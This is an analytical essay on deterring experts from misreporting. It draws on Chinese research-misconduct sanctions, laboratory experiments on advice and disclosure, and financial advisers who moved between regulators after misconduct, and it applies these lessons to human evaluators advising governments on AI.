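Retractions are the most obvious measure of whether joint punishment deterred fraud by Chinese researchers, and they rose steeply after 2018. *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted 14,445 retracted papers whose first author worked in mainland China. The yearly number stayed between 253 and 325 from 2012 to 2018, then climbed to 5,668 in 2023.

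Part of the rise in retractions reflects growth in publishing. Chinese output grew from about 417,000 papers in 2012 to 1.07 million in 2023. From 2012 to 2019 journals retracted about 0.10% of papers on average, and at that rate there would have been about 1,100 retractions in 2023. The retraction rate had risen to 0.53% by then, so growth explains at most a fifth of that year's retractions.

Closer checking explains much of the rest. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by the journal *Nature*, which found that the publisher Hindawi issued more than 9,600 retraction notices in 2023, about 8,200 of them for papers with Chinese co-authors. Hindawi had a problem with paper mills, firms that sell fabricated papers and data. All publishers together issued nearly 14,000 notices that year, three-quarters of them for papers with Chinese co-authors, so Hindawi's clean-up accounts for nearly 80% of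 the Chinese total. (*Nature*'s count is higher than Shi and colleagues' count because it includes papers with any Chinese co-author.)

Hindawi alone doesn't explain China's high share of retractions. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) found that authors in China had the largest share of retractions at all ten publishers. They wrote about a sixth of the papers but made up half of the affiliations on retracted ones. The typical delay before a retraction also differed 40-fold between publishers, so a country whose researchers favour publishers that retract quickly will appear to have more fraud in any given year than one whose researchers favour slower publishers.

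Retraction counts are also hard to interpret because they go by the date of the notice, which often comes years after the fraud. A fair test would group papers by publication year and follow each group for the same length of time. The published cases do prove that the scheme failed to stop some people. The July 2026 notice includes a paper based on bought data and published in March 2024, more than five years after the memorandum.

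Surveys avoid the problem of detection but can be hard to compare. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a survey, published in 2024, of junior doctors at 17 large hospitals in south-west China, in which 53.7% admitted at least one form of research misconduct and 49.0% admitted falsifying or fabricating something. The second figure was about 2% in the international surveys of scientists mentioned earlier, but the Chinese question was much broader because it also covered false literature and annotations. The survey suggests that misconduct was still common after the reforms, but it can't show whether misconduct had become rarer, because nobody had put the same question to similar doctors before 2018.

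The gain from cheating probably matters more in these hospitals than the penalty. The image specialist Elisabeth Bik told *Nature* that doctors had to publish papers to get jobs or promotions, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Few doctors had time for research, and a paper mill could supply the papers they needed. China banned cash rewards for papers in 2020, which lowered *g* at about the same time as joint punishment was meant to lower *W*, so even if misconduct had fallen, it would be hard to tell which reform was responsible. In Times Higher Education's *Crackdown on Chinese research misconduct 'not a game changer'* (2026), academics similarly argued that the 2026 order does nothing about the root causes.

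### The national review of retracted papers

In November 2023 the education ministry ordered universities to list every paper retracted in the previous three years, explain each retraction and investigate any misconduct. They had until 15 February 2024, according to Library Learning Space (2024). *Nature* counted more than 17,000 retraction notices in English-language journals alone for papers with Chinese co-authors since the start of 2021.

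The review could have produced the best evidence anywhere on why researchers misreport, because universities had to separate misconduct from honest error. But no national totals appear to be public. The Publication Plan's *Reviewing retractions and research misconduct* (2024) reported that the ministry's next steps were unclear. It also quoted Li Tang, a science policy researcher, who was more hopeful and said that integrity takes time to cultivate but "China is on the right track". In September 2026 the science ministry was still running a campaign against retracted papers and urging other departments to check them routinely.

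Tang may be right that a rise in retractions is a sign of progress. Fanelli and his colleagues also looked at repeat offenders in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, and found that authors in countries with misconduct policies had more retractions each. This is to be expected if investigators who found one false paper then checked the author's others.

### Changes in the method of cheating

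Chinese retractions offer some evidence that blocking one method of cheating leads researchers to use another. In *Long march for healthy research ecology* (2019), Yang, a former president of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, describes five campaigns against misconduct since about 2000. In one, universities and the foundation, which is the country's main funder of basic research, began to run theses and grant proposals through software that detects copied text.

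Shi and colleagues found that plagiarism was the leading known reason for retraction from 2012 to 2014. Its share then fell, and by 2021 to 2023 the leading reasons were fake data, fake peer review and duplicate publication. One explanation is that people who would once have copied a paper began to buy one, because a newly fabricated paper passes a similarity check. That would be worse for anyone relying on the results, since plagiarised findings may be true and invented ones usually aren't. The change could also reflect journals getting better at spotting fake data, and the number of plagiarised papers could have risen even as their share of retractions fell.

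In AI evaluation too, checking for one kind of falsehood may lead people to cheat in ways the check doesn't cover. If a government began to inspect test logs, for example, an evaluator who wanted a particular result could choose easier tasks instead of falsifying the logs.

### A before-and-after study that could be done

No one appears to have published a before-and-after study of the joint-punishment scheme or of the expert bans. The Chinese records are better suited to such a study than the American records, which include almost no offenders who were not banned. Roughly 600 of the 1,462 Chinese authors held responsible were not disqualified. The notices name them, and many of the three-year bans imposed in 2021 and 2022 have now expired.

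Researchers could check the later papers of both groups for fake images and data. Institutions probably disqualified the worse offenders, so the researchers would have to adjust for that. Co-authors of the same paper who received different penalties would be the closest comparison, though their roles in the fraud also differed.

### Due process

Under the 2022 rules, the employer investigates the researcher, decides the case and hears the first appeal. The researcher can then appeal to the department above the employer, whose decision is final. Because an employer may protect a valuable professor, the ministry threatens budget cuts and bans on hosting projects for institutions that shield offenders, according to the State Council of China. This threat counters the employer's bias but may also push universities towards finding researchers guilty.

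The system has several protections for accused researchers. They must have a chance to respond, and people with ties to either side can't take part in the investigation. If the employer sets up an expert group, at least five specialists must assess the scientific questions. Investigators may be lenient if the person was only negligent and did little harm. Experts punished under the 2026 order can also sue.

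Critics also object to the range of penalties. BioEdge's *Research integrity, Chinese style* quotes *Nature*'s warning that researchers could face punishments that "have nothing to do with research". Records stay in an archive after a penalty ends. One reply is that the harshest measures are optional and that officials now seem to use the database mainly within science. This is reasonable, but it depends on trusting officials not to use powers they have.

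### Who takes the blame

First authors, who usually do most of the work and are often junior, made up 43% of those held responsible in the cases that Peng and colleagues studied. Corresponding authors, who answer for the paper and are often senior, made up 34%. Compared with authors in the middle of the list, first authors were about 55 percentage points more likely to be held responsible, and corresponding authors about 50 points more likely. First authors were also more likely to receive penalties of more than five years.

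This doesn't prove that institutions sacrifice junior staff, because the study has no data on age or rank and a first author who bought the paper deserves the heavier penalty. Recent cases are mixed. In the July 2026 case of bought data, the corresponding author received a ten-year funding bar and the first author a three-year one. In May, Nankai University ended a postdoctoral researcher's contract over a flawed paper, but it only removed one corresponding author as dean and gave the other a warning, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese universities vow zero-tolerance to academic misconduct* (2026).

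A panel of AI experts would face the same question. If a government punished only the person who ran a test, the senior adviser who signed the report would have little reason to check it.

### Political use

The agencies that decide whom to punish answer to the same leadership that receives the advice. The 2018 signatories include the Party's propaganda and organisation departments, and no independent body controls the database. The 2022 rules also let an institution reduce the penalty of someone who makes a major contribution to the country, so the state can be lenient toward people it finds useful. *科研計畫抄襲代寫騙經費 中國46名學術人員挨罰* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times, presented the punishment of 46 academics in January as part of the Party's wider anti-corruption drive.

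The cases announced in 2026 involve bought papers, false data, plagiarism and misused grants, and give no sign that officials are using the rules against unpopular opinions. Some began outside the state. In April a blogger known as Student Geng publicly accused four prominent academics of misconduct, three of whom had served as deans or associate deans. In August the National Natural Science Foundation revoked their funding and titles, ordered them to return more than 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million) and barred them from applying again for three to seven years, according to ETV Bharat's *China Sacks 4 Top Professors, Launches Sweeping Crackdown Against Academic Misconduct* (2026). President Xi Jinping had called for stricter standards nearly two months before the announcement.

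These cases are only partly reassuring, because officials choose which ones to publish. A government could also silence an adviser by checking that person's old papers more closely than anyone else's. If it found a result that really was false, the punishment would look the same as one given in good faith.

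## Laboratory experiments on dishonest advisers

American and Chinese officials chose whom to punish, so the scientists they sanctioned already differed from other scientists, which makes it hard to tell what the sanctions did. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to different rules and pay them according to what they do. The researchers also know the true answer, so they can measure how far someone's report departs from it. The experiments most relevant to advisers come from economics and psychology, and the participants were mostly students playing for small sums.

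### Experts whose customers cannot judge the service

A driver often can't tell whether a car needed the repair that the mechanic recommended. A government that commissions a test of an AI model is in a similar position. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) created such a market with 936 undergraduates, who earned an average of €14. They played in groups of four experts and four customers for 16 rounds.

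In each round, an expert posted prices for a cheap treatment, which cost the expert 2 points to provide, and an expensive one, which cost 6. The customer needed the expensive treatment half the time, but had to decide whether to buy without knowing which one they needed. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the customer and an insufficient one nothing. If the customer refused, each player received 1.6 points. If the customer accepted, the expert learned what the customer needed, then chose which treatment to provide and which price to charge.

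Experts most often asked 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one. At those prices, when a customer needed the costly treatment, an honest expert earned 8 − 6 = 2 points after costs. An expert who provided the cheap treatment but charged for the costly one earned 8 − 2 = 6. Cheating therefore earned the expert 4 extra points, or €1.

The researchers tested 16 versions of the market by switching four rules on and off. Liability forced experts to provide a sufficient treatment. Verifiability forced them to charge for the treatment they had provided. Reputation let customers recognise experts who had treated them before, and competition let customers choose among all four experts.

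With none of these rules, experts gave the cheap treatment to 53% of the customers who needed the costly one, and only 45% of possible sales took place. Liability raised sales to 82%, and the share of possible gains from trade that players captured from 18% to 84%. Verifiability barely changed either figure. In theory it should have worked as well as liability, but the theory assumed that experts would set prices that gave them the same profit on both treatments, and they rarely did. At prices of 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one, an expert who billed honestly earned 4 points on the first and 2 on the second.

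In AI evaluation, access to test logs would be the equivalent of verifiability. Logs can show which test an evaluator ran, but not whether a different test would have found more.

Liability worked so well partly because the software prevented experts from providing an insufficient treatment, rather than penalizing them for it. The result therefore doesn't show how experts respond to a risk of punishment. Dulleck and colleagues also point out that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets, because courts often can't establish whether a treatment worked.

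The threat of losing customers did little to improve treatment. In the versions without liability, reputation or competition, customers bought again in the next round 57% of the time after a sufficient treatment and 32% after an insufficient one. But when customers could recognise experts, the rate of insufficient treatment was 56%, about the same as when they could not. Sales rose to 63%, so customers trusted the experts more without getting better treatment. Competition mainly lowered prices.

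In the version with no rules, 27% of experts still provided the right treatment in every round. This is some evidence that conscience, which the deterrence condition leaves out, keeps some experts honest.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The EU and UN panels both rely on members to disclose their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, 67 Carnegie Mellon University students played advisers and 80 others tried to guess the value of coins in six jars.

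The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it contained between $10 and $30. Guessers saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away, after reading an adviser's suggestion, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers were paid on the same scale for the accuracy of the guess. Others earned up to $5.50, with higher pay the further the guess was above the true value. The researchers disclosed this incentive to the guessers in one group but not in another.

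| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings from the guess | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers also gave their own best estimates privately, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Their suggestions exceeded these estimates by $0.82 when they had no conflict of interest, $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 when it was disclosed. These gaps are good evidence that many advisers knew they were exaggerating.

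Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both mechanisms.

Guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The harm to them is less certain than the effect on advisers, because the fall in guessers' earnings from $1.59 to $1.25 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most people also underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so inflated advice sometimes pushed guessers toward the truth.

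Cain ran an experiment in which 261 people advised on or guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each guesser kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. FORRT's database of replications lists one replication of Cain's 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, published by Sunita Sah in 2019, and records it as successful. But Sah found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice.

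Other experiments have given different results. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing their interests, and did not expect listeners to react strongly to the disclosure. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure could help if advisers were able to avoid a conflict of interest. That finding applies better to an expert who can turn down a consultancy before joining the EU panel than to a UN panel member whose main job is at a technology company.

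*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found across six experiments that people could trust advice less after a disclosure and still feel more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would hurt the adviser. Officials who work with the same experts for years might feel this pressure too.

Adding a second adviser may not help either. Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that advisers gave more biased advice when they knew the recipient had access to a second adviser.

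### Combining disclosure with a fine

In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) tested whether a penalty changes the effect of disclosure. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. Each investor had 100 points, worth $10, and could bet any of them on a guess at a hidden number between 1 and 100. A guess within 10 of the number doubled the bet, and any other guess halved it. The adviser knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so an unbiased suggestion was 38. The adviser earned 100 points, plus 40% of the investor's guess if the investor placed a bet.

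In some versions, investors could choose in advance to have the adviser fined 25 points if the bet failed and the advice was more than 10 away from the true number. Doing so cost the investor 10 points and brought no compensation.

Without disclosure, advisers missed 38 by an average of 20 points, whether or not investors could fine them. With disclosure alone, they missed by an average of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With both disclosure and fines, they missed by an average of 10, significantly less than in the other three groups. Investors' guesses also became more accurate.

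The fine should not have deterred a purely selfish adviser who knew how investors would behave. Raising an investor's guess by 40 points earned the adviser 16 points. Only 15% of investors in the group with both rules chose to fine a bad adviser, so the expected fine was at most 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 points. It would have deterred such an adviser only if they thought a fine was at least 64% likely. Advisers may have overestimated the risk or may have wanted to look fair. Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment that experts believe they face, and they might overestimate the chance of a sanction that nobody has yet used.

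Church and Kuang's experiment suggests that disclosure and penalties work in combination, and that the UN panel, which requires disclosure but sets no penalty, has only the weaker of the two. But their fine was unusually reliable because the researchers knew the right answer. A bad adviser whom an investor had chosen to punish was certain to pay the fine if the bet failed. In real disputes, an adviser can usually say that the evidence was unclear. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments favourable to disclosure make lying unrealistically obvious. Cain co-wrote the original study and so has an interest in this argument, but Church and Kuang also acknowledge that their threat would probably be weaker outside the laboratory.

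### Losing clients after bad advice

The nearest laboratory equivalent of exclusion is a client who drops an adviser. Deck and Tracy (2021) ran such an experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* with 72 people, half of them advisers. Advisers estimated the value of two jars of coins. Clients then chose between two advisers, using their average star ratings from earlier clients, and picked a jar. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client and another 50 cents if the client picked jar A.

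Afterwards, the client learned the value of the chosen jar and the rough value of the other one, and rated the adviser. One extra star in the ratings made clients about 32 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser.

When clients did not know about the 50-cent bonus, advisers showed no bias toward jar A. When the researchers told clients about it, advisers valued the same jar 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. This bias was small for jars worth about $18, and clients' ratings hardly changed. The advisers who exaggerated did so by amounts that clients couldn't distinguish from honest error. Each extra dollar in the estimate made a client about 8 percentage points more likely to pick jar A, so adding 52 cents earned the adviser about 2 cents per client, compared with the 75 cents at risk if a client went elsewhere.

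Deck and Tracy had no group without ratings and could only compare their results with earlier studies, so their experiment doesn't prove that fear of losing clients kept the other advisers honest. The effect of disclosure was only marginally significant in a stricter analysis that accounted for repeated answers from the same person.

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz found that participants readily passed on information about each other's reputations, which others used to exclude members who had behaved selfishly. This helped groups cooperate, but selfishness is easier to see than a false report. Exposure alone may have less effect, since in *Dishonesty under Scrutiny* (2014) people lied just as often when an observer knew who they were or could tell the victim about the lie.

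### Detection, penalties and displacement

In the deterrence condition, a 15% chance of losing 100 points and a 75% chance of losing 20 have the same expected loss. People might respond to them differently, but none of these experiments varied the chance of detection separately from the size of the penalty. Dulleck and colleagues note that Huck, Lünser and Tyran found much stronger effects of reputation in a similar market where customers always detected cheating. The two markets differed in other ways, but this indirect comparison supports the view that the effect of exclusion depends heavily on detection.

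None of the experiments tested displacement directly by policing what advisers told one audience and then giving them a second audience to mislead. The market for treatments provides a partial test, because experts could cheat the same customer either by providing too little treatment or by providing the cheap treatment and charging for the costly one.

When liability prevented insufficient treatment, the rate of overcharging was 75%, compared with 88% without any rules. When verifiability prevented overcharging, the rate of insufficient treatment was 60%, compared with 53% without any rules. Neither difference was statistically significant. Blocking one kind of cheating didn't clearly increase the other, though overcharging was already so common that it had little room to rise. Customers also paid more under liability, an average of 7.8 points per treatment instead of 7.1.

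### Reputational caution

Exclusion can also affect what honest experts say. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. If the client follows risky advice, everyone sees whether it succeeds, and the expert's reputation rises or falls accordingly. Safe advice is never tested, so the expert's reputation stays the same. On an AI panel, the risky option might be a warning that contradicts the prevailing view and that later evidence could disprove.

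Let *G* be the gain in reputation if the risky advice proves right, *L* the loss if it proves wrong, and *b* any reward for being right. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

*c* = *L* / (*G* + *L* + *b*).

The model's main condition is *cG*′ ≤ (1 − *c*)*L*′, where the primes mark the rate of change as an expert's reputation rises. That is, a better reputation must add at least as much to the expected loss from failure as to the expected gain from success. The cutoff *c* then rises with reputation, so the most respected experts need the strongest evidence before they take a risk.

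Suppose that a strong expert's warnings prove right 80% of the time and a weak expert's 40%. A panel thinks there is a 25% chance that a newcomer is strong. By Bayes' rule, a correct warning raises that to 40% and a wrong one lowers it to 10%. The newcomer would gain or lose 15 points, so a warning improves their reputation on average only if they are more than 50% sure of the danger. A senior expert whom the panel thinks 75% likely to be strong would rise to about 86% after a correct warning and fall to 50% after a wrong one. Because the gain is 11 points and the loss is 25, the senior expert's cutoff is about 70%. If both are 60% sure of a danger, the newcomer speaks up and the senior expert keeps quiet.

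Lukyanov and Vlasova do not model exclusion, but it is easy to add. Suppose the panel sometimes mistakes an honest but wrong warning for misreporting, and the risk of exclusion adds 15 points to the newcomer's *L*. *L* doubles to 30, and the cutoff rises to 30/45, or 67%. If the panel never made that mistake, the cutoff would stay at 50%. A reward worth 15 points for correct warnings would bring it back to 50%. Telling the panel to accept fewer warnings would not affect the cutoff, because in this model a warning that nobody acts on can't damage the expert's reputation.

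Fear of exclusion can also push reports toward what a panel already believes. Suppose that 5% of evaluators are dishonest and always report that an AI model can escape its test environment, while the rest honestly report the results of tests that are right 90% of the time. If the panel thinks the chance that the model can escape is only 10%, a report that it can should raise the panel's estimate of the chance that the evaluator is dishonest from 5% to 23%. If the panel already thought escape 90% likely, the same report would raise that estimate only to 6%. An honest evaluator with a surprising result therefore has a reason to soften it. Lukyanov and Vlasova cite a related theoretical model by Stephen Morris, in which advisers suppress true but extreme statements to avoid seeming biased.

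The theory does not always predict caution. If success adds more to an established expert's reputation than to a newcomer's, the cutoff can fall as reputation rises. Newcomers may also take risks to build a record. Reassurance can be risky for an AI expert too, because an accident could show that it was wrong. An expert who feared this more than raising a false alarm might exaggerate a danger. Lukyanov and Vlasova provide no data, so it is unclear how often their condition holds, although some advisers did become more guarded after a prosecution.

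### From students to senior scientists

The stakes in these experiments were small. Cheating a customer was typically worth €1, and the fine for bad advice was $2.50. A senior scientist advising a government might lose a career or gain a lucrative relationship with a developer. Larger penalties would discourage lying and larger gains would encourage it, but the experiments can't show which effect would be greater. They are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how many experts would lie.

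Students also had little reputation at stake. Church and Kuang kept players anonymous and described their roles in abstract terms so that participants' views of real financial advisers wouldn't affect how they played. Deck and Tracy reset the advisers' ratings several times. Scientists appear under their own names, and their colleagues may remember a false report for decades. Their years of training in professional norms might also make them more honest than students, or better at justifying a biased judgment.

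Experiments often measure deliberate lies, but Cain and Banker argue that conflicts of interest mostly affect people who believe their own advice. A sanction for knowing or reckless falsehood would not apply to an evaluator who sincerely interprets every ambiguous result in a client's favour. Unnecessary treatment was rare in the main experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, but it seems to be a serious problem in medicine, where insurers often pay and doctors can face lawsuits for doing too little.

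Researchers could study the problem more realistically by recruiting working AI evaluators and giving them models with planted weaknesses. Some evaluators would face exclusion from later paid work for a false report, and others would not. All of them could also sell a report to a second client who checked less carefully. Because the researchers would know what each model could do, they could count false reports to both clients, including those that nobody caught.

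## Barred financial advisers who carried on elsewhere

In the United States, a financial adviser who loses the right to sell shares can often go on selling investments under an insurance licence, much as an expert sanctioned for misreporting might move to a second client who checks less carefully. Regulators publish advisers' disciplinary records, so researchers can follow people from one regulator to the next. Nobody has managed to do this with scientists after a misconduct finding.

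### The public record and who can bar an adviser

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokers, who buy and sell shares and other securities for clients. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. FINRA can fine brokers, suspend them or bar them from the industry. In 2020 it barred 246 people and suspended 375.

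It also runs BrokerCheck, a free website that shows each broker's job history, qualifications, customer complaints, and regulatory and criminal cases. The site generally keeps a broker's record for at least ten years after they leave. The record is not complete, because brokers can apply to have complaints deleted.

But FINRA is only one of several regulators. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) explains that the SEC and state securities regulators supervise investment advisers, who usually manage a client's money for a fee. Other regulators cover futures trading, and state insurance departments license insurance agents, who can sell annuities. These are contracts that pay out an income, often linked to the stock market. A customer may see little difference between an annuity and a fund that a broker recommends.

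A FINRA bar doesn't cancel an insurance licence. In 2008 FINRA barred Terrence Pipenhagen, alleging that he had lost clients' money and then sent them false account statements to stop them withdrawing the rest. In 2010 the federal futures regulator fined him $150,000 and ordered him never to apply for registration. In July 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance licence in Florida, where his licensing dated to 1978, according to *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025).

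False account statements are misreporting, but most of the misconduct in these studies is probably of other kinds. The researchers count settled customer disputes, awards to customers, dismissals after allegations, and regulatory, criminal and civil cases as misconduct. Many of these concern unsuitable products or excessive trading to earn commission. The findings below are therefore about dishonest or careless advisers in general.

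### Dismissal and rehiring

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses BrokerCheck records to study about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms the share was more than 15%. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and other firms hired 44% of those within a year. PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* also reports the 44% figure.

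The new employers tended to have more misconduct on their own records, and they were less desirable and paid less. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". They suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know how to check an adviser, while others use a clean reputation to attract customers who do. Misconduct was concentrated at firms with retail customers and in counties with low education, older populations and high incomes.

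About a third of advisers with misconduct records were repeat offenders, according to the article's abstract. Honigsberg and colleagues, citing a page of the same article, put the share at about a quarter. Dismissal penalised advisers by costing them income, but it did not reliably keep offenders away from customers.

If half of the offenders lose their jobs and 44% of those find another within a year, about 28% of all offenders are out of the industry a year later. That figure overstates how many stop giving financial advice, because Egan and colleagues counted anyone who disappeared from BrokerCheck as having left finance.

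### Moving to another regulator

Honigsberg and colleagues tested that assumption by matching BrokerCheck with the registers of the other regulators. Their first study found that 395,887 people gave up their FINRA registration between 2010 and 2020, and 133,827, about a third, were still registered elsewhere. Most of these were investment advisers, and about 51,000 were insurance agents.

About 7% of FINRA brokers had a misconduct record, compared with 11% of those who left FINRA but stayed in finance and 16% of those who stayed as insurance agents. More than 90% of those who stayed in finance already held another registration when they gave up their FINRA one, so no regulator had a natural occasion to examine them.

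The study's figures also imply that, among departing brokers with a misconduct record, 49% of the men but only 29% of the women continued in finance. This may be because employers are less willing to give women a second chance.

The study then compared how often people acquired new misconduct entries.

| Group | New misconduct per year, no earlier record | New misconduct per year, earlier record |
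|---|---|---|
| Current FINRA brokers | 0.40% | 2.54% |
| Former brokers still in finance | 0.24% | 2.65% |
| Of these, investment advisers | 0.22% | 2.33% |
| Of these, insurance agents | 0.22% | 2.83% |

Former brokers with clean records were less likely to offend than current brokers, so changing regulator is not a sign of dishonesty. Among brokers with a record, former brokers were slightly more likely to offend than current ones. The gap was wider for serious misconduct, at 2.59% a year for former brokers and 2.00% for current ones.

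The 2025 study found that 92% of former brokers in insurance had a licence to sell annuities, which is more worrying than if they had switched to selling car insurance. Fewer than 15% could sell home or car insurance. To check whether they were actually selling, the researchers looked up 100 of these former brokers online. At least 60 were selling insurance products, and most of the other cases were unclear.

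The strongest evidence that a sanction can push people elsewhere comes from two rules that FINRA proposed in 2018 and 2019. The first made it harder for firms to hire brokers with records of serious misconduct. The second allowed FINRA to make firms with many such brokers set money aside for customers' claims. About 4,060 brokers, or 0.6% of the total, counted as high-risk in 2018. Honigsberg and colleagues found that these brokers became significantly more likely to leave, relative to other brokers at the same firm in the same county and year. Almost all of the effect came from those who also held an insurance licence.

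Of the high-risk brokers who left, 98% had an active insurance licence when the researchers checked. The share among all targeted brokers is probably lower, because the insurance data listed only people who held a licence in 2022 and so missed joint licence holders who had given up both licences by then. Still, the rules clearly moved many people from a stricter regulator to a weaker one. Some states act against one in 100 insurance agents a year and others against one in 1,000, and customers have no national website where they can look up an agent's misconduct.

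The value of the alternative job also mattered, as the deterrence condition predicts. The median broker earned about $13,000 a year more than the median insurance agent, but the gap varied between states. Brokers with serious misconduct were less likely to leave for insurance in states where the gap was wider. They were also less likely to make that move where the insurance regulator had a larger budget or imposed more fines per agent, though these effects were smaller. The study didn't test whether brokers in those states behaved better.

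### How much misconduct stopped and how much moved

The 2022 figures allow a rough estimate of the displacement rate, the share of the fall in one channel that reappears in others. If 1,000 brokers with a misconduct record who left FINRA had instead stayed and behaved like other brokers with a record, about 25 of them (2.54%) would have had new misconduct each year. The study's tables imply that between 46% and 52% of such brokers carry on under another regulator. If 500 do, and 2.65% of them offend each year, about 13 offend elsewhere, so the displacement rate is about half. For serious misconduct alone, which leaves out customer disputes, the rate is between 52% and 60%.

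The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The brokers who left would have offended as often as those with a record who stayed. In fact the leavers had longer records. If 4% of them would have offended each year, the displacement rate would be only a third.
- People who appear on no register cause no more harm. Some may give financial advice without a licence.
- Other regulators detect misconduct as well as FINRA does. If they catch half as large a share, the true number elsewhere is about 26 a year, and the departures have stopped nothing.
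- New entries reflect new conduct. Honda (2025) found that detection in BrokerCheck data generally comes late, so some entries made after a move may concern what the broker did before it.
- Offences under the second licence began after the move. Many brokers already sold insurance, and some of the 13 cases may have occurred there anyway.

The estimate also leaves out the people who replace those who leave. If 1,000 brokers with clean records take over the work, about four of them will offend each year, and the net reduction falls from 12 cases to 8.

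Most of the brokers in these figures resigned or lost their jobs, and a bar might have different effects. The 2025 study's percentages imply that about 1,500 of the departing brokers had been barred in some way, and that just over half of those still held a registration elsewhere, nearly always in insurance. The count of 1,500 looks low given that FINRA barred 246 people in 2020 alone, so the share is only a rough guide. But it does not suggest that barred people are less likely than others to carry on elsewhere.

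Honigsberg and colleagues recommend creating a single public database covering every kind of financial adviser and requiring regulators to report what they do when another regulator refers a case to them. These measures would be milder than China's joint punishment because each regulator would still make its own decision. The database would mainly help customers and regulators who check it.

### Payments to drug advisers after the vote

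The nearest parallel in scientific advice concerns money that experts receive after giving the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve new drugs, and it screens members for financial ties beforehand. *Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), an investigation for the magazine *Science*, examined payments to members afterwards. It used a federal database of drug companies' payments to doctors to look up 107 physicians who had advised on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014.

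A majority later received travel costs, consulting fees or research support from the maker of a drug they had voted on or from a competitor. Forty received more than $10,000, including seven who received more than $1 million. The payment records cover 2013 to 2016 (Medical Xpress, 2018), but the drugs were approved from 2008 onward, so the analysis would have missed any payments made soon after the earlier votes.

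The FDA's screening missed these payments because they came after the members had declared their interests. MDedge's *Conflicts of interest among FDA advisers* reports that the investigation also found ties that predated the reviews. Screening could in principle catch those, so they point to a failure of enforcement rather than a gap in the rules.

The members have a reasonable defence. Drug companies and the FDA both seek out leading specialists, so many members would have received the money without ever joining a committee. A payment of $1 million may be a grant for a clinical trial at the physician's hospital, not a personal fee. Payments from competitors are also hard to explain as a reward for a favourable vote. The payment totals do not show that anyone voted dishonestly. To test this defence, researchers would need to compare the members with similar specialists who never served, and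 those who voted for a drug with those who voted against it.

The agency can fairly say that it cannot screen advisers for contracts they have not yet been offered. US law forbids federal advisers to take part in decisions affecting a company with which they are already negotiating a job, but it can't easily address an unspoken expectation that companies will reward advisers who favoured them.

The case differs from the brokers' because no sanction made the members move elsewhere, and nobody has shown that the screening caused companies to pay later instead of earlier. But it shows that a reward can fall outside the period a rule covers. The gain *g* in the deterrence condition may arrive when the expert no longer has an advisory role to lose. The EU's AI panel appears to have the same gap, because its rules on declarations apply only to applicants and serving members. To cover later payments,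 a government could require members to keep declaring their income for some years after they leave, and reserve the right to exclude them from future panels if they don't.

### Where an excluded AI adviser could go

Nobody has tracked what an AI adviser did after exclusion, so the following is inferred from how these outlets work. None of them requires a licence that a government could withdraw along with a panel seat, except where licensing of evaluators has begun.

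| Outlet | Who could check the work | How a false finding could return to government |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | The employer, since outsiders rarely see the data | In the developer's own safety reports |
| Think tanks and campaign groups | Editors, colleagues and sometimes funders | In briefings and responses to consultations |
| Litigation | The judge and the other side's experts | In judgments that regulators have to follow |
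| Media | Journalists and readers | Through public pressure on ministers |
| Other governments | Their own officials, if they know of the exclusion | In shared assessments and joint tests |

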